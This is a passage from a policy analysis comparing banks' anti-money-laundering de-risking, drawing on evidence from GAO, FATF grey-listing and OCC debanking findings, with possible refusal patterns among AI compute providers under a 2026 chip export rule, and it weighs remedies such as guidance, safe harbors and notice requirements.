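The reply still has some merit for customers who split their work among accounts under different company names, since the bills alone would not connect those accounts. A simple check at a lower level of use would be a cheaper compromise than identifying the owners of every account. If 5,000 accounts use more than a twentieth of the threshold, and asking each for its owners costs $100, the check would add $500,000. A customer whose project is big enough to require the thorough check would then have to spread it over at least 20 accounts to avoid both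 checks, which would be awkward for a large training run.

### Who would pay for checks on compute customers

If every provider had the same duties, they could pass most of the cost on to customers. The customer who wants 2,000 chips would hardly notice a $25,000 investigation on an $18 million order. If only US providers had the duties, they would have to absorb more of the cost or risk losing orders to foreign competitors.

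The reseller would lose far more by refusing the order, since the revenue would pay for 720 such investigations. Its profit would be smaller than the revenue because it has to pay the larger cloud provider for the chips, but probably still many times $25,000. Estimates of compliance costs that count only staff time and software omit this lost profit.

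## De-risking: when whole groups of customers are refused

Most customers bring in far less than the order for 2,000 chips would, and checking some types of customer can cost a firm more than it earns from them. The firm may then stop serving everyone of that type, which regulators call de-risking.

### What counts as de-risking

The Treasury defines de-risking as a bank ending or restricting relationships "indiscriminately with broad categories of customers" instead of managing each customer's risk (Rosenberg, 2023, *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*). The definition in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 is wider because it also covers a bank that drops a single customer to avoid managing the risk. GAO excludes cases in which the bank had credible evidence of suspicious or illegal activity. Therefore, estimates of how common de-risking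 is depend on the definition.

A bank de-risks when it stops serving a whole group of customers, such as used-clothing exporters, including those with perfect records. This differs from closing the landscaping company's account because nobody can explain its cash deposits, where the bank judges one customer on the facts. It also differs from refusing a company under sanctions, which the law requires. If a bank's managers turn away a gun rights group because they dislike its views, that is political discrimination, often called "debanking".

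### Why a bank drops harmless customers

A bank has a financial reason to drop a customer when the cost of checks plus the expected penalty (the chance of a fine times its size) is larger than the profit the customer brings in. The following figures are invented, and assume a fine of $10 million:

| Customer | Yearly profit before checks | Cost of checks | Chance of a fine | Expected penalty | Profit left |
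|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | $500 | $50 | 0.0001% | $10 | $440 |
| Charity working in a war zone | $1,500 | $4,000 | 0.01% | $1,000 | −$3,500 |
| Small money transmitter | $6,000 | $8,000 | 0.02% | $2,000 | −$4,000 |
| Large import-export company | $250,000 | $20,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $180,000 |

The bank drops the charity and the money transmitter (a firm that sends money abroad for its customers). It keeps the import-export company, which is 25 times as likely as the transmitter to get the bank fined. The bank also leaves the refused customers' losses out of its calculation.

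A bank with many customers of one type can serve each of them more cheaply. If a specialist team costs $200,000 a year, that comes to $40,000 per customer at a bank with five money transmitters, but $2,000 at a bank with a hundred. A few banks may therefore specialize in a risky group while all the others refuse it.

AML rules caused a refusal if the bank would have kept the customer had the checks and fines cost nothing. In the table, the bank would have kept both the charity and the transmitter. If the bank had been losing money on the transmitter even before the cost of checks, the rules would not have caused that refusal. Researchers can seldom apply this test directly because banks do not publish their profit on each customer.

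### Businesses near the Mexican border

The most detailed US evidence comes from a 2018 Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of the border with Mexico. GAO surveyed 406 banks, including all 115 that operated in the border region, about accounts they had closed or refused between 2014 and 2016. The weighted response rate was slightly under half.

About 80 percent of the border banks had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Many of these closures seem to have been decided case by case. Of the banks that closed accounts, 93 percent said they had done so after filing suspicious activity reports on the accounts, and 80 percent said they had done so because customers had not adequately answered questions. Two very large banks made most of the closures reported for 2016, but those closures came to less than half a percent of the two banks' accounts.

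The banks' policies toward certain types of customer look more like de-risking. About three-quarters limited or refused accounts for money services businesses such as money transmitters, and similar shares did so for foreign businesses. Eighty percent of border banks said one reason was that such customers drew closer attention from regulators. One bank had stopped serving wholesalers that sold used clothing to Mexican buyers for cash, because it could not tell where the cash came from. Another avoided a whole border town, fearing that a penalty for mistakes there could shut down the bank.

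Even when a bank appears to have judged a customer individually, it may close the account for reasons that have little to do with the customer's conduct. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after one to four suspicious activity reports. Some banks also told GAO that they had filed reports on activity they did not think was suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners. If a bank did both, a customer could lose an account over activity that the bank did not consider suspicious.

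A closed account could be a serious problem for a business. The owner of a produce company told GAO that her bank had closed her account because of the amount of money arriving from her Mexican affiliate. She needed almost seven months to open another. Produce importers often wire money to Mexican farmers, who immediately withdraw it in cash to pay their workers. This is normal in the industry but looks like laundering to a bank that doesn't know the business.

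GAO also studied why banks closed branches across the United States. A county the government had designated as a center of drug trafficking was about 11 percentage points more likely to lose a branch the next year than a similar county without the designation. But the most urban counties were 22 points more likely to lose one than the most rural, and counties with younger or richer residents also lost more branches. These patterns suggest that mobile banking had a large effect. Six of ten border banks that discussed their closures said AML compliance played no part.

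AML rules very likely caused some refusals along the border, since most banks there named regulatory attention as a reason, but GAO could not say how many. Its branch model also could not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the crime, because places with more laundering produce more suspicious activity reports.

### Money transmitters and charities

The case against AML rules is strongest for money transmitters, because the rules themselves created the work that made these accounts unprofitable. A bank has to consider whether a transmitter checks its own customers properly. One border bank told GAO that it lacked the staff to review transmitters' procedures and visit their offices, and another said the accounts brought very high risk and very little reward.

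GAO (2018) also interviewed 12 money transmitters serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All had lost some of their bank accounts over the previous decade, and nine had turned to other channels, such as cash couriers. Twelve firms are too few to represent the industry, and GAO was looking at countries where problems were likely. But the result is worrying, because investigators can trace bank transfers much more easily than cash, so the shift may undermine the rules' purpose.

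Charities that work in conflict zones have similar difficulties. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits, about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks. Most of the problems were delayed transfers, higher fees and requests for unusual documents, and far fewer nonprofits had lost an account. A delay can do harm if the money is for food or medicine. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that nobody benefits when organizations doing legitimate and sometimes life-saving work have to move suitcases of cash.

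The survey is less informative about the cause. A charity sending money to Syria may run into sanctions and terrorist financing laws as well as AML rules, and a bank that requests documents rarely explains which of these prompted the request. The bank may also earn so little from the charity that any extra work makes the account unprofitable.

### Foreign banks and countries on FATF's lists

Banks also de-risk other banks. A small bank in the Caribbean that wants to send dollars needs an account at a correspondent bank, a larger bank with access to the US payment system. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of banking authorities and three-quarters of large international banks reported that the number of these relationships had fallen. The number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to payment data collected for central banks and the Financial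 Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

AML rules were only part of the reason banks ended correspondent relationships. According to a research note from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, banks surveyed by the Financial Stability Board most often cited profitability, costs and changes in business strategy. Compliance is one of those costs, but large banks were also leaving many foreign markets after the 2008 financial crisis. The value of payments kept growing while the number of correspondents fell, so much of the business moved to the banks that remained, but this does little to help a country that has lost its last good correspondent connection.

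FATF's lists offer a better test because FATF adds specific countries to them on specific dates. Besides its short list of high-risk countries, FATF keeps a longer "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their AML systems. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from the bank messaging network SWIFT and found that countries added to the grey list received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

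*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a much larger effect on investment and other capital, with inflows falling by an average of 7.6 percent of a gray-listed country's economic output. Some of that drop may have had other causes, because countries with weak AML systems often have political or financial problems that drive investors away.

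Listing a country is part of the AML system, so these studies are the most direct evidence that the system can reduce business with a whole country. They do not show whether the lost payments were criminal or innocent. FATF does not ask banks to avoid grey-listed countries, or even to apply stricter checks to all their customers there, but a bank with little business in such a country may find it easier to leave.

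### Profit or regulation

In its April 2023 de-risking strategy, the Treasury concluded that profitability was the main reason banks drop customers, and recognized that compliance costs affect profitability. The law firm Davis Polk objected that the strategy played down the government's role, because compliance costs and the risk of enforcement make many of these accounts unprofitable. Money Laundering Watch's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) also criticized the strategy's explanation of the causes as weak.

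The critics are right that "profitability" does not show whether AML rules caused a refusal. Banks would count both the transmitter in the table and a customer who never made them any money as unprofitable, but AML rules caused only the transmitter's refusal. A more useful study would have collected each group's revenue and compliance costs separately from banks.

### The fair-banking order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, on August 7, 2025, mainly to address political discrimination. The order condemns refusals based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on a lawful business that the bank disfavors for political reasons. It says banks must instead base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It gave regulators 120 days to look for banks with discriminatory policies and 180 days to remove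 "reputation risk" from their examiners' manuals.

The OCC published its findings on October 14, 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of bank documents. It concluded that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to refuse or restrict customers because of their beliefs or lawful business. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), banks restricted industries including coal mining, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

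Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, reports that PNC declined a line of credit to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its owners' conservative views, and that Capital One refused both abortion rights organizations and a gun rights group. The head of the OCC called the evidence "irrefutable", but the agency could not determine how widespread political refusals were, and not every case showed that politics had caused the refusal. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reports that banking experts suspected political motives behind the OCC's report.

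The OCC accepts that AML duties can justify turning a customer away, but it has warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". Such a pretext is hard to disprove because a bank usually keeps its reasons confidential and is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalized a rule, effective June 9, that stops their examiners from criticizing a bank over reputation risk. The rule, *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (OCC and FDIC, 2026), argues that nobody could measure this risk consistently and that examiners' criticisms based on it could not predict bank failures. The Federal Reserve had proposed similar limits in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

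The rule restricts only regulators, so a bank can still turn away a customer to protect its own reputation. Examiners can also still criticize a bank's handling of illicit finance, as long as reputation risk is not the real reason. The rule should help a gun shop whose bank feared examiners' disapproval. It will do much less for a money transmitter, whose bank is worried about the cost of checks and the size of a possible fine.

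### How the mechanism would work for compute

Providers of computing power could make the same calculation as banks. Suppose a provider charges $2 per chip-hour, keeps 10 percent as profit, and fears a penalty of $10 million for serving a forbidden customer. It checks every customer with foreign connections, however small the order:

| Customer | Order | Profit before checks | Cost of checks | Chance of a penalty | Profit left |
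|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 8 chips for three months | $3,500 | $5,000 | None | −$1,500 |
| Start-up with foreign investors | 100 chips for six months | $88,000 | $25,000 | 1% | −$37,000 |
| Front company | 2,000 chips for six months | $1.75 million | $25,000 | 5% | $1.2 million |

The provider would refuse the laboratory because of the cost of checks and the start-up because of the possible penalty, but it would accept the front company. Raising the penalty to $100 million would not solve the problem, because the provider would then refuse both the front company and an honest foreign company that placed the same order and had a 2 percent chance of causing trouble.

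The size threshold in the November 2026 chip rule could prevent many of these refusals. Eight chips supply about 1 percent of the computing power that the rule treats as significant, and 100 chips about 13 percent. If the provider had no other customers who might be restricted, it would have no reason under the rule to investigate the laboratory or the start-up. But the threshold applies to all of a data center's restricted customers combined, so a provider already close to the limit might avoid anyone whose ownership looked complicated.

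Small resellers are the customers most like money transmitters. A cloud company that sells through a reseller has to worry about customers it never meets, just as a bank has to worry about the people who use a transmitter. Checking a reseller's procedures takes work, and a small reseller brings in little revenue. If cloud companies respond as banks did, some will stop selling through small resellers, and a few large resellers will take over the business. This would make the market easier to supervise, but the start-ups and laboratories that buy from small resellers would have fewer suppliers.

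Researchers with ties to listed countries could have trouble getting service even when no rule forbids serving them. The APPG on Fair Business Banking (2024), a group of British members of parliament, describes how conflicts involving countries such as Somalia, Iran and Russia led banks to send account-closure letters to members of those communities in Britain. The group had spoken to many of those affected and believed that most had done nothing wrong, but it did not measure how common the letters were. A compute provider nervous about what "robust due diligence" requires could easily treat an Iranian name or a degree from a Chinese university as a reason to refuse a customer. A US provider that refused people because of their ancestry might violate an 1866 civil rights law that protects the right to make contracts.

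The chip rule could also affect whole countries, as FATF's grey list does. The rule names five countries where the government suspects buyers divert chips, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider consequences such as import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A provider planning a data center might avoid a country that it expects to be listed or penalized next, even if its customers there have done nothing wrong.

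### Anthropic's ownership limit

The clearest known case of a US AI company refusing a whole category of customers began in September 2025. Anthropic already banned the use of its models in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that governments such as China's could legally force these companies to share data or work with intelligence services, wherever they operated.

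Anthropic therefore barred any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in the unsupported regions, according to the Daily Tribune (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and called it the first time a major US AI company had formally excluded customers based on foreign ownership.

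Anthropic's limit resembles de-risking because it applies to a harmless design firm in Singapore as well as to a military contractor, if both have a Chinese majority owner. But the motive is different, since the banks in GAO's study mostly dropped customers who weren't worth the trouble, while Anthropic gave up customers who may have been quite profitable. Anthropic also announced and explained the exact limit, so customers could find out whether they were excluded.

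An ownership limit still leaves difficult cases. In the example, the second holding company owns 60 percent of the first, which owns 80 percent of the customer. If the second holding company were in Shenzhen, it would control the customer, but multiplying the stakes would put its share at 48 percent, just below Anthropic's limit. The limit would not apply to a Paris company founded and owned by a Chinese researcher, because it concerns ownership by companies.

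Anthropic's policy covers AI services, not rented chips. No data center appears to have announced that it will refuse a whole group of customers because of the November 2026 rule. Operators could keep restricted customers' computing power separate, as Morrison Foerster suggests, instead of dropping those customers. Better evidence should come after February 17, 2027, the license deadline for existing services. The government could then compare the number of license applications with the number of contracts data centers ended.

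### When exclusion is the purpose

Supporters of export controls could reply that bank rules and chip rules have different aims. Bank rules are supposed to keep out criminals but not honest customers, so refusing an honest charity is a mistake. The chip rule is meant to exclude a whole category of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to undermine the ability of companies headquartered in the listed countries to use advanced US chips. Requiring a data center to prove that each Chinese company was dangerous before refusing it would defeat that purpose.

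Refusal is a good answer to a company in Shenzhen that wants 2,000 chips, and it is no more de-risking than a bank's compliance with sanctions is. The rule still allows for licenses, so a provider that refuses every such company without applying for one goes further than the law requires, though the cost of an application may be a sensible reason to refuse.

The reply does not cover customers outside the category. The government chose to base the rule on where companies have their headquarters and to exempt small amounts of computing power. It did not forbid service to a Chinese citizen's company in Paris or to a university laboratory with eight chips. If providers refuse these customers to be safe, they exclude people the government decided not to exclude, without adding any security that the government thought worth requiring. Some of the refused customers may also turn to Chinese providers,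 which would work against the rule's purpose.

A refusal usually does less harm in computing than in banking. Somebody without a bank account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, while a laboratory refused by one compute provider can often find another or use an older computer. But a start-up whose only product is an AI model could fail if several providers refused it because they used the same screening software.

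### Remedies tried in banking

US regulators have repeatedly told banks that they do not have to drop whole groups of customers, but banks often don't believe them. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the agencies review how their rules led banks to refuse customers. Davis Polk describes a gap between the agencies' policies on high-risk customers and what examiners seem to expect. The Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy therefore recommended training examiners and updating the old manual for examining money services businesses, but the Treasury admitted that its proposals were unlikely to be transformative, at least individually.

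Guidance should work better for compute, because the rule is new and providers have not spent years seeing examiners contradict the guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security could state which documents satisfy "robust due diligence" and make clear that a provider far below the threshold need not investigate small customers. That would remove the cost of checking the university laboratory in the example, at almost no cost to the government.

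A safe harbor protects a firm from punishment if it follows certain steps. The 2020 Act gives US banks a narrow one. If law enforcement asks a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open, regulators may not punish the bank just for keeping it open. This doesn't help most money transmitters and charities, because no investigator has asked for their accounts to stay open.

A wider safe harbor for compute could protect a provider that had completed a list of checks and ignored no warning signs. The start-up in the table would then bring in $63,000 after the cost of checks, and the provider would accept it. The provider would still refuse the laboratory because of the cost of the check. A safe harbor would also make the front company more attractive to the provider if its false documents satisfied the list. The protection should therefore end as soon as the provider learns something that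 does not fit the customer's story.

In 2023, Britain decided to require banks to give most customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing a payment account. The requirements apply to contracts made since April 2026, with exceptions for financial crime. Larger businesses can still agree to contracts without these protections, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Customers can also complain to an ombudsman, which the Financial Conduct Authority says can look at confidential information without endangering a criminal investigation and can order a bank to keep an account open or reopen it.

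This remedy would suit compute well. The November rule does not involve secret reports, so a provider is generally free to tell a customer that it could not establish where the parent company was headquartered. An honest start-up could then supply better documents. A front company might use the same explanation to improve its false documents, so the provider should name the missing information without describing how it detects deception. If Congress later required providers to file suspicious activity reports, an independent reviewer like the British ombudsman could handle cases where the provider could not explain its decision.

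The European Union gives consumers who live there legally a right to a payment account with basic features, and large British banks must offer something similar. These accounts help people whom banks don't find profitable. However, the FCA said in 2023 that the British rules excluded businesses and charities, so the right does not cover most of the groups that banks de-risk.

A general right to computing power would be hard to justify because, unlike a bank account, advanced chips aren't needed to receive wages. A limited right might make sense for researchers. Basic bank accounts have no overdraft, which limits what the bank can lose, and a basic compute account could be limited to a few chips. The customer would still have to prove their identity, because even a small amount of computing power can be enough for hacking. Governments could also buy computing power and lend it to universities,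 which would help laboratories without forcing a company to serve anyone.

Compute rules could ban discrimination by adopting the standard in the fair-banking order, an individual and objective assessment of risk. This standard cannot apply fully to export controls that depend on a company's headquarters, but it could apply to all other customers. A provider would have to refuse companies that the law restricts unless it had a license, but it could not refuse a start-up in Berlin only because its founder was born in Tehran. A regulator could check this by sending providers pairs of applications that differed only in the founder's birthplace and comparing acceptance rates.
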